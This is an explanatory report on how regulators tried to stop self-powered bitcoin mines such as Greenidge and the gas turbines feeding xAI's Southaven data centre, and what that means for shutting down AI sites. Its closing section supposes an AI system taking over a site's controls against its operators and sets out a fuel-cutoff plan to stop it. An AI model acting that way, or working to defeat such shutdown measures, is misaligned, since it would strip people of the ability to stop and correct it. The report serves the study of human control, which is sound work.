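Greenidge began testing bitcoin mining there in 2019. In the first half of 2021, the mine used 54.9% of the plant's electricity behind the meter, according to the New York State Department of Environmental Conservation's *Decision of the Regional Director* (2024). That was an average of 26 megawatts, as much as five of the example sites. The plant's emissions, including those from producing its gas, averaged about 166,000 tons a year from 2017 to 2019 and reached 514,000 tons in 2021.

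This did not break the permit, which allowed 641,878 tons of greenhouse gases a year, enough for the plant to run at full power all year. The limit was that high because the state had set it for the equipment, without restricting how Greenidge used the electricity. The department therefore had no excess emissions to punish. It got a chance to act when the company applied to renew the permit in March 2021.

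About 4,000 people and organisations sent comments, according to *DEC denies Greenidge air permit renewal after months of consideration, public feedback* (2022). On 30 June 2022 the department refused the renewal under New York's climate law. The law requires agencies to consider whether a permit would interfere with the state's emissions targets. If it would, the agency must explain why the permit is justified anyway and identify ways to reduce the harm.

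The department rejected Greenidge's argument that its plant was too small to matter, because the same argument would apply to every individual plant. Greenidge put the plant's emissions at 0.23% of New York's 2030 limit, but the correct figure was 0.39%. The lower figure is the plant's share of the state's 1990 emissions.

It also considered whether the grid needed the plant, and found that the plant's closure from 2011 to 2017 had caused no known reliability problems. So the state could shut Greenidge without risking blackouts. That might not be true of a larger plant that supplied more of its power to the public.

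The Greenidge plant never had to stop, because New York's administrative procedure law keeps a business's old licence in force until the agency makes a final decision, as long as the business applies for renewal on time. If the agency refuses, the licence continues until the deadline for challenging the refusal, or until a later date set by the court that reviews it. The rule protects businesses from having to close just because an agency is slow. Under it, Greenidge's five-year permit lasted more than nine years.

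| Date | What happened | Why the plant could keep running |
|---|---|---|
| **6 September 2021** | The permit reached its expiry date | Greenidge had applied for renewal six months earlier |
| **30 June 2022** | The department refused renewal | Greenidge requested a hearing within a month |
| **22 September 2023** | An administrative judge agreed that renewal conflicted with the climate law, but allowed a hearing on whether it was justified | The department had made no final decision |
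| **8 May 2024** | The department cancelled the hearing and upheld its refusal | Greenidge still had time to go to court, and sued in August |
| **14 November 2024** | A state court overturned the refusal | The renewal application was open again |
| **7 November 2025** | Greenidge and the state settled | The state agreed to process a new permit |

### The ruling that both sides won

Judge Vincent Dinolfo ruled in November 2024 that the climate law let the department refuse a permit. But he found that its use of that power was "arbitrary and capricious" and affected by legal errors, as The Energy Mag's *Court Sides with Greenidge, Invalidating DEC’s Denial of Bitcoin Mining Permit* (2024) reports. Greenidge would get another chance to show why its plant was justified.

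Earthjustice, an environmental law group that represented the plant's opponents, also claimed victory. Its *New York Supreme Court Upholds DEC's Authority to Enforce Climate Law* points out that the judge accepted the finding that Greenidge's emissions conflicted with the state's climate law. That gave the state a precedent to use against other plants, but it didn't help Greenidge's neighbours, because the plant kept burning gas.

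The state hurt its own case by cancelling the hearing. If the department had let Greenidge present its evidence in 2024, the decision would have come later, but a refusal might have survived in court. Instead, the department tried to finish the case quickly, and six months later it had the application back.

Greenidge appealed the finding that the state had the authority to refuse, and asked the court to stop the case from returning to the department during the appeal. The appeals court denied that request in February 2025. The two sides agreed to withdraw the appeal after the November settlement, and the court dismissed it in February 2026, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Greenidge Generation LLC v. New York State Department of Environmental Conservation*.

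Witness hearings were due to start the week after the settlement. Earthjustice objected in *Governor Hochul Abandons NY Climate Law and Communities in Back-Room Deal* that the settlement would let the plant run for at least five more years.

In its announcement, Greenidge promised to cut its permitted emissions by 44% and its actual emissions by 25% by 2030. In March 2022, before the refusal, it had offered to cut permitted emissions by 40% by the end of 2025. After more than three years of litigation, the state had secured a cut in permitted emissions that was four percentage points larger but due five years later. The new limits would be binding, as the earlier ones would have been.

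The cut could be smaller in practice than it sounds. If Greenidge measured it from the old limit of 641,878 tons, the new limit would be about 359,000 tons. That is 7% below Earthjustice's figure of 388,000 tons for carbon dioxide emissions in 2023, so the company must have based its 25% figure on a different year or method.

### What has happened to the plant since

Under the settlement, the state was to issue the final permit after a period of public comment. It is unclear whether it has. Low earnings have threatened the mine more than the regulator did. Mantius (2026) reports in *Dresden power plant could shift from Bitcoin mining to AI data centers* that in the first half of 2026 Greenidge spent 1.7 times a bitcoin's value to mine one.

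In July 2026 the company renamed itself Vulcan Infrastructure and Power and announced plans to move into AI. It has asked to draw up to 260 megawatts from the grid and already has approval for 60. If it used the full amount, the site would go from a net seller of electricity to a net buyer. It would also depend on the grid operator for most of its power, so officials could shut down much of the computing without acting on the air permit.

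The state has since paused permits for data centres that use 50 megawatts or more, but the Department of Environmental Conservation would not say whether the pause covers Vulcan's plans (Misdary, 2026, *Upstate NY crypto mine seeks to become data center*). In November the company was designing an AI facility of only 14 megawatts, with modules replacing existing equipment. *What an AI project at Dresden could mean for Seneca Lake* (2026) reports that the plan was still preliminary and existing operations were continuing.

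### A moratorium on generating your own power to mine

Greenidge also prompted a law aimed at other power plants. In 2021, after news coverage of the plant, Anna Kelles, a state legislator from the area, proposed a three-year halt to energy-intensive mining (Mantius 2021, *Crypto mining moratorium bill targets big energy users*). On 22 November 2022, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a narrower law that halted new air permits for two years for fossil-fuel plants that supplied mines behind the meter.

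Lawmakers elsewhere often restricted mines that used the public grid and left self-powered mines alone. New York did the opposite, because its legislators worried that old fossil-fuel plants would reopen. But a plant owner might have been able to get around the law by selling all the plant's electricity to the grid and letting a mine next door buy power from the grid, with the same emissions as before.

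The law also exempted every plant whose owner had already applied. Earthjustice's *Another Decision Upholds Denial of Cryptominer Greenidge Generation’s Air Permit* names two such plants, Greenidge and a gas-fired plant in North Tonawanda owned by the mining company Digihost. The moratorium therefore closed neither of the gas-burning mines that had made it a political issue. It may have discouraged investors from restarting other plants, but nobody can count how many.

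New York's moratorium on permits for fossil-fuel plants that power mines expired on 22 November 2024, eight days after the Greenidge ruling. Plant owners could then apply again, but the department could test their applications against the state's climate law, an authority Judge Dinolfo had just confirmed in that ruling. Legislators had also ordered a study of mining's environmental effects, which could support stricter rules later.

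The July 2026 pause on data centres applies a different test, based on how much power a site uses, regardless of whether it generates that power itself. A small gas-burning mine of the kind the 2022 law blocked could fall below the 50-megawatt threshold.

### Can an air permit stop a mine that is already running?

Permit rules cover almost any site that burns fuel. Montana's rules would normally cover a single large engine, and Pennsylvania required approval for equipment on a remote well pad with no grid connection. Neither state needed a law about cryptocurrency. The rules would not cover a miner using hydropower or solar panels, which produce no exhaust, but a site that must run day and night usually uses gas.

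Regulators did much worse at stopping mines. None in these cases used an air permit to close a running mine for good. Greenidge kept mining for more than three years after the state refused to renew its permit. Diversified got approval for both its pads after breaking the rules, which gave other companies little reason to wait for permission.

But the two failures had different causes. New York tried to close a plant that had a valid permit and had applied on time to renew it, so the law protected it from closure while the case continued. Diversified had no such protection at pad A because it had never obtained a permit for the engines. Pennsylvania could have fined the company and sought an order to keep the engines off, much as Alberta's regulator did with Link Global, but it chose to let Diversified correct its paperwork.

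A permit system gives regulators the most power before construction, as with the Mojek plant in Alberta, and a moratorium can hold up a whole class of projects without any inspections. Once a plant has its permit, the owner can make the state prove its case at every stage, and each delay lets the owner keep earning money from the machines. Montana would have a harder task than New York, because Crusoe's permit has no expiry date and the department would need grounds to revoke it.

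The New York law that kept Greenidge's permit in force also lets an agency suspend a licence immediately if public health, safety or welfare requires emergency action. A gradual rise in one plant's carbon emissions would have been weak grounds for an emergency suspension.

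## Does the experience with mines carry over to AI data centres with their own power?

The experience with mines carries over only partly. AI data centres with their own power plants are much larger than the off-grid mines that regulators have closed, so they are easier to find and more dependent on a big gas pipeline. They also earn far more per hour, which gives their owners more reason to resist closure, and they have powerful allies who can help. The best test so far is the gas turbines that the AI company xAI ran without air permits in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2026 the state set dates for switching them all off, but the company had proposed those dates.

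### How miners moved into AI

Crusoe, the flare-gas miner, sold its mining operations to the bitcoin company NYDIG in 2025 and turned to AI data centres. Its best-known project is a 1.2-gigawatt campus in Abilene, Texas, for Oracle and OpenAI, which has a permit for about 360 megawatts of on-site gas turbines. Greenidge, now called Vulcan, is trying to make the same change at its plant in New York. Core Scientific, one of the largest American miners, agreed in 2024 to convert mines into data centres for the AI cloud company CoreWeave, but those sites draw their power from the public grid.

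These mining companies bring access to power and land, and experience with generators. They can't reuse their mining machines, which can only mine, and AI chips need better buildings, heavier cooling and faster network links. A mine at an oil well can stop when the gas runs low. A large AI training run is harder to interrupt because it spreads one calculation over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so a failure in one part can stall the rest. Most remote flare-gas sites are therefore poor places for large AI projects, and developers look for big pipelines instead.

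### How much power AI sites generate

In early 2026, Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, counted 46 planned American data centres that would generate power on site, with a combined capacity of 56 gigawatts. Developers often announce more than they build, so these figures are a better guide to their plans than to how much equipment is running.

The figures for Southaven are firmer because the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026) lists the capacity and arrival date of every temporary turbine on the site. In July 2026 there were 69, rated at 1,776 megawatts in total and expected to produce about 1,700 in local conditions. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that the entire Bitcoin network used 1,230 megawatts of off-grid power, so this one AI site could generate more power than all the world's off-grid bitcoin mines were using.

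xAI's first data centre, Colossus 1 in Memphis, has a permit for 15 turbines of the smallest type used at Southaven, which comes to 247 megawatts. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had 3.6 gigawatts of data centres under construction by November 2026, according to Knuhtsen, Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*. That figure describes the size of the sites, and some of their power may come from the grid.

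### Thermal images in Memphis

The fight over xAI's turbines began at Colossus 1 in the spring of 2025. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal group that works for local opponents, published aerial photographs showing 35 turbines there. xAI had applied for a permit for 15. The mayor of Memphis said that only 15 were running and that the company was storing the rest on the site.

The law center then commissioned aerial thermal images, which showed that 33 of the turbines were hot. The images could not show how much power each turbine was producing, but they were good evidence against the mayor's account. The law center got this evidence without access to the site, a gas meter or any company records.

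In July 2025 the county health department granted a permit for 15 turbines and required xAI to control their emissions. So the first dispute ended much like the one over Diversified's gas wells in Pennsylvania, with approval granted after the equipment had started running.

### How Southaven grew from 18 turbines to 69

That same month, xAI's subsidiary MZX Tech acquired land in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line from Memphis. The turbines there send power through their own transformers and lines to Colossus 2, a data centre about a mile away in Tennessee. The data centre therefore has its own power plant, although the plant is in another state. Mississippi's air regulator can act against the turbines but has no authority over the computers.

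On 25 July xAI told the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality about its plans. Four days later the department replied in a two-paragraph letter that the turbines needed no air permit. It considered them "mobile" because each would stay on a trailer, and "temporary" because each would stay for less than 12 months. The NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) describes the letter. (The NAACP is an American civil rights organisation, and it sued xAI over the turbines in April 2026.)

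The smallest of these "mobile" turbines is almost 100 feet long and weighs over 90 tonnes. Some of the others weigh twice as much. According to the NAACP, the company had set them on concrete pads and connected each one to electricity, gas and water lines.

xAI added turbines without telling the state in advance. When the number reached 46 in May 2026, the department said that the company didn't have to give notice, according to Mississippi Today's *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* (2026). Outsiders therefore had to piece together the count from photographs and documents. The last column of the table shows how many turbines were on the site by each date, going by the arrival dates in the company's inventory.

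| Date in 2026 | Public count | Basis | Company's inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3 March** | 27 | Aerial photographs | 27 |
| **14 April** | 33 | Aerial photographs | 37 |
| **Mid-June** | 57 | Court filings | 60 |
| **14 July** | 59 | Regulator's emails | 67 |
| **30 July** | 69 | The state's order | 69 |

The June count comes from Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026), and the emails come from Stanciuc's *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (2026). The filings and emails were probably out of date by the time they became public. The photographs had to be taken repeatedly, and although they matched the company's inventory in March, they showed four fewer turbines than it listed in April.

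The inventory also shows that the lawsuit did little to slow xAI. The NAACP sued on 14 April, and by 15 July the company had added another 32 turbines totalling 900 megawatts. Link Global had similarly kept its 8.85-megawatt Westlock plant running in Alberta while the regulator pursued its other two plants.

### Is a turbine on a trailer a "mobile source"?

The American Clean Air Act lets citizens sue a polluter after giving 60 days' notice, even if the state regulator has decided not to act. The NAACP used this right to ask a federal court to stop the turbines until xAI had permits for them. It argued that the first 27 turbines could emit about 1,730 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, and that a plant needs a strict federal permit if it could emit more than 250 tons.

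The case depended on the meaning of "mobile". Mississippi's air rules exempt mobile sources but don't define them. Federal rules define a mobile source as a motor vehicle, a nonroad vehicle or a nonroad engine, and a turbine that can't move under its own power could only be a nonroad engine. But an engine doesn't count as a nonroad engine if the Environmental Protection Agency's standards for new stationary sources apply to it. Those standards cover any gas turbine that can burn more than 10 million British thermal units of fuel an hour, which is enough to generate about 1 megawatt. The smallest turbines at Southaven produce 13 megawatts.

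The agency updated these standards in January 2026. The new rule treats a turbine as stationary if it does not propel itself while working, even if it is mounted on a vehicle to make it portable. In the passage that the NAACP quotes, the agency added that it had historically regulated even portable turbines as stationary sources. The rule also covers temporary turbines as stationary sources, with a separate limit on nitrogen oxides for those that stay at a site for up to 24 months.

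On 30 October 2026, Judge Debra Brown agreed with the NAACP that the turbines were not mobile sources and refused to dismiss the case. She found that the state had "fairly notified" xAI of its view, but that this view did not bind the court (Stan, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, 2026). The decision did not settle whether xAI had broken the law (Bot Mutiny, *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*, 2026). Other courts don't have to follow it, but it makes the trailer argument riskier for the next company that tries it.

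The NAACP had asked on 6 May for an immediate order to stop the turbines while the case continued. Reports of the October decision mention no ruling on that request. Alberta's regulator, by contrast, issued its first order against Link Global one week after its enforcement staff filed their case. xAI could keep running because the state regulator sided with it, which left private citizens to bring the case in a slower court. It had no old permit like Greenidge's, which stayed in force through years of appeals.

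### The government joins the case

In June, the U.S. Department of Justice filed *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal*, which asked the court to let it join the lawsuit and to dismiss the case with prejudice. That would have barred the NAACP from bringing the same claims again. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, and the Defense Department's chief digital and AI officer also asked for dismissal. DiGangi (2026) reports in *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit* that the Defense Department called the data centre critical to national security.

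xAI made the same argument to an appeals court in October. Its brief stated that the American military relied on Grok, xAI's chatbot, "for targeting operations in an ongoing military conflict", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). A declaration filed in the case credited Grok with helping American forces strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours.

Judge Brown let the government join the lawsuit but ruled that it could not end the case on its own (The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*, 2026). Four days later, the government filed a complaint asking the court to declare that the lawsuit could not continue if the government objected. Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026) reports that the complaint described the case as an attempt "to shut off the power supply" for computing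 that the military needed.

The military argument may be exaggerated, because xAI could presumably run the software the armed forces use on other computers if one site closed. But a court deciding whether to stop the turbines has to weigh the public interest, and judges are usually reluctant to overrule the military on what it needs.

### Did anyone order the turbines off?

On 30 July, Mississippi's environmental commission issued an order, which the company had agreed to, setting a final date for each of the 69 turbines, the last being 14 July 2027. The order also barred the company from adding turbines after 15 July 2026. Nine turbines with a combined rating of 270 megawatts had arrived in the week before that cut-off.

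Most of the turbines must stop by the end of the 12 months that the state originally allowed. The order gives 13 of them, which have the best pollution controls on the site, until the end of 2026 because the company was waiting for delayed parts for its permanent plant. A turbine that runs past its deadline loses its status as a mobile source and needs a permit. The commission and the company also agreed that running the turbines without permits had not broken Mississippi's air permitting rules, and the order includes no fine.

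The first 11 turbines were due to stop by 28 August, and at the end of the month the company announced that it had powered down 11 (Bennett, 2026, *SpaceXAI says 11 turbines shut down at Southaven facility*). They had a combined rating of 290 megawatts, only slightly more than the nine turbines that arrived in July had added. In early December the schedule still allowed the other 58 turbines, rated at nearly 1,490 megawatts in total, to run.

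Environmental groups objected that the order would let xAI pollute illegally for another year, according to the Memphis Flyer's *Environmental groups call out SpaceXAI and MDEQ over agreed order*. But the order also requires the company to report every two weeks which turbines it has stopped, information that officials lacked before. Alberta's regulator had to send inspectors to find out whether four generators were off. But Mississippi, too, relies mainly on the company's own reports, unless someone checks the turbines from the air with a thermal camera.

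The order also won't reduce the site's computing for long, if at all. xAI is replacing the temporary turbines with 41 permanent ones that have a combined capacity of 1.2 gigawatts. The state took about seven months to issue an air permit for them, in March 2026. The temporary turbines mainly let xAI start computing without waiting for that permit and the construction that followed.

### Comparing a mine with an AI site

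| | Off-grid gas mine | AI site like Southaven | Effect on enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Size** | About 1 to 10 MW in most documented cases | About 1,700 MW | Fewer sites to watch |
| **Visibility** | Small, often remote | Visible from the air, with a long trail of documents | Easier to find |
| **Gas supply** | A well or small gas plant | A major pipeline | Harder to replace if cut off |
| **Moving** | Ship the machines | Ship the turbines; copy the software | Closure may not stop the work |
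| **Lost income per megawatt-hour** | About $50 | Possibly $3,400 | More reason to resist |
| **Political backing** | Usually little | State and federal governments | Harder to close |
| **Aim of enforcement** | Save power, cut pollution or end mining | So far, cut pollution and noise | A safety aim would demand more speed |

Nobody needs a tip-off to find a power plant as large as the one at Southaven. At full output, its turbines would burn fuel at a rate of about 4,900 megawatts, assuming the same 35% efficiency as in the example of the 5-megawatt mine. About 3,200 megawatts of that would leave the plant as waste heat, roughly as much as the midday sun delivers to 3 square kilometres. The rest would reach the data centre as electricity and turn into heat there.

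Neighbours also noticed the plant and complained of a constant hum, and residents filed a proposed class action over the noise in June 2026 (Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*). Noise had revealed the gas-powered mines in Alberta too, but there the regulator responded to the complaints by opening an investigation.

A company that wanted to hide its data centre would build a smaller one. The 5-megawatt example site could hold roughly 2,500 advanced AI chips if each needed 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking. From the outside it would look much like a mine, with the same engines, heat and fuel use. But it wouldn't send traffic to public mining pools, which is one of the better ways for officials to find a mine. The experience with mines therefore carries over best to small AI sites, which matter less than the giant ones unless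 a developer can link many of them or needs only a few thousand chips.

At full output, the Southaven turbines would need about 10.8 million cubic metres of gas a day, roughly 0.4% of US gas consumption. Only a major pipeline can deliver that much. A miner who loses one well can truck his engines to another, but few other places could supply an AI site of this size. Lorries carrying diesel couldn't replace the pipeline either, because even if all the turbines could burn it, they would need about 350 tankers a day.

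Cutting off the gas would also do little harm to the public, because the turbines supply xAI's own computers. It would do more harm if the plant shared its output with the grid, as Kazakhstan's 70/30 scheme requires.

Turbines are easy to move for their size, and xAI brought in 42 of them in less than four months. The data centre can't be moved with them, because its value lies in its building, cooling and networks as well as its chips. An order against the site therefore does more lasting damage than an order against a mine, whose owner can load the machines onto a few lorries.

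A mine that loses power stops mining until its machines run again somewhere else, but a finished AI model may already be running in several other data centres, and its owner can copy it to another in hours. Closing an AI site would do more to stop a model still in training, because few other sites could take over a very large training run.

An hour's stoppage would probably lose an AI data centre far more revenue per megawatt-hour than it loses a mine. The example mine earns about $6,300 a day from 120 megawatt-hours, or $52 per megawatt-hour. Knuhtsen and colleagues suggest that 10 gigawatts of SpaceX data centres could bring in over $300 billion a year, or about $3,400 per megawatt-hour. That forecast is optimistic, but even a quarter of it would be about 16 times what the mine earns per megawatt-hour.

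Fines that would ruin a miner may therefore hardly affect an AI company. The NAACP is seeking up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court treated each of the 69 turbines as a separate violation, the total would be $8.6 million a day, or about $210 for every megawatt-hour the turbines could generate. That is four times a miner's income, but only 6% of the income of an AI company that earned the forecast amount, and such a company might decide to pay and keep operating.

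An order to stop is harder to treat as a business expense than a fine, because a company that defies a court risks larger penalties and its managers could go to jail. A large company also can't disappear as easily as a small miner. Link Global was insolvent by the time it had to pay and left more than half of its penalty unpaid, whereas SpaceX has rockets, satellites and government contracts that it would not want to risk.

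Some miners had political backing, and many Iranians suspect that state-linked mines escaped the raids. But no national government went to court to keep a self-powered mine running in any of the documented cases. In contrast, the federal government tried to end the court case over the AI data centre at Southaven, and the state regulator declined to enforce the permit rules there.

This support could weaken. In November 2026 American voters overwhelmingly rejected data-centre projects on local ballots (Harress, 2026, *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*). Local hostility can block a new site but has much less effect on one that is already running. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had just announced two more data centres in Southaven.

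A government that closes mines to protect its grid can succeed by closing most of them, but one trying to stop a dangerous AI system could fail because of a single site. It might also have only hours to act, and no self-powered site in these cases closed that quickly. Link Global took six days to stop four generators for one night, and Mississippi gave xAI almost a year to retire its last turbine. But neither regulator was treating the matter as an emergency, so these delays don't show how fast a state could act in one.

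### Power, heat and fuel as signs of large-scale computing

Researchers studying how countries could verify each other's compliance with AI limits have also considered electricity and heat. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) examine ten ways of detecting unauthorised training runs or data centres. Five need little or no cooperation from the suspected country: remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. All five could also help to find a self-powered mine, though energy monitoring would have to rely on fuel records instead of utility meters.

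The research group Epoch AI already does part of this. Its Frontier Data Centers Hub, launched in 2025, tracks the largest AI sites using satellite images, permits and other public documents. The researchers count and measure the cooling units on and around the buildings to estimate how much power the computers can draw. This works whether the electricity comes from a utility or from turbines next door, because the computers give off the same heat.

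Both approaches work best on very large sites in the open. An estimate based on cooling equipment shows how much computing a site could do, but not whether the chips are training a new model, answering customers' questions or sitting idle. Inspectors would need access to find that out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining security features in the chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and methods that depend on people, such as whistleblower programmes.

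The Southaven case suggests that ordinary paperwork deserves more attention in this research. The best account of the site's power is the inventory attached to the state's order, which gives the model, capacity and arrival date of every turbine. Photographs and thermal images showed outsiders that the company was using far more turbines than it had acknowledged, and helped create the pressure that led to the inventory. A hostile government would not publish such a list, so foreign inspectors would have to rely mostly on such images.

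### What if the operators will not or cannot obey?

The most serious objection to drawing lessons from mining is that the shutdowns depended on people who feared fines, prison or the loss of their property. Link Global's own staff switched off its generators, and the owners of Yunnan's hydropower stations stopped selling to miners when the province ordered them to. A closure order would achieve nothing if an AI site's operators were willing to accept any penalty, or if they could not obey because an intruder, or an AI system acting against their wishes, had taken over the site's controls.

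The objection overstates how much the authorities relied on cooperation. Police in Abkhazia took a miner's machine from his flat while he was at work, and Iran's inspectors have seized about 250,000 machines from mostly unwilling owners. But these raids hit small sites on the public grid, so they don't show what would happen at a large, guarded site with its own generators.

The better reply is that a gas-powered site can't run without people and equipment outside its fence. To stop the Southaven turbines against the operator's will, officials could proceed as follows:

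1. The pipeline company closes the valve on the line that feeds the plant. Large valves of this kind can usually be turned by hand, so a worker could close one even if someone had tampered with the remote controls.
2. The turbines burn what is left in the pipe. At full output they use 125 cubic metres of gas a second. A kilometre of pipe half a metre wide, at 50 times normal air pressure, holds about 9,800 cubic metres, which would last less than 80 seconds.
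3. The utility disconnects any grid supply, and police stop fuel deliveries by road.
4. The computers run on batteries and any stored fuel until these are empty.

This plan still depends on pipeline workers, utility staff and police officers obeying orders, but the site's operators don't directly control them. Like the Chinese power stations that stopped supplying mines, the pipeline company has more to lose by defying the government than by losing one customer.

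The plan is untested, because officials in the documented mining cases never closed a fuel valve on an operator who refused to stop. Even in Alberta, the regulator never ordered Link Global's supplier to cut off the gas. Closing the valve would almost certainly work, because the physics is simple. It is less certain how long officials would take to decide and whether they would have clear legal authority to give the order.

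Other data centres would be harder to cut off. An owner with his own gas wells has no outside supplier, so police would have to get to the wells or the generators. A site with solar panels and batteries, or its own nuclear reactor, has no fuel line to close. If the government wants the site to keep running, as the American government does at Southaven, the pipeline company and the police will not act against it. Foreign governments would then have to rely on diplomacy, sanctions or force, and raids on cryptocurrency mines don't show how well those would work.
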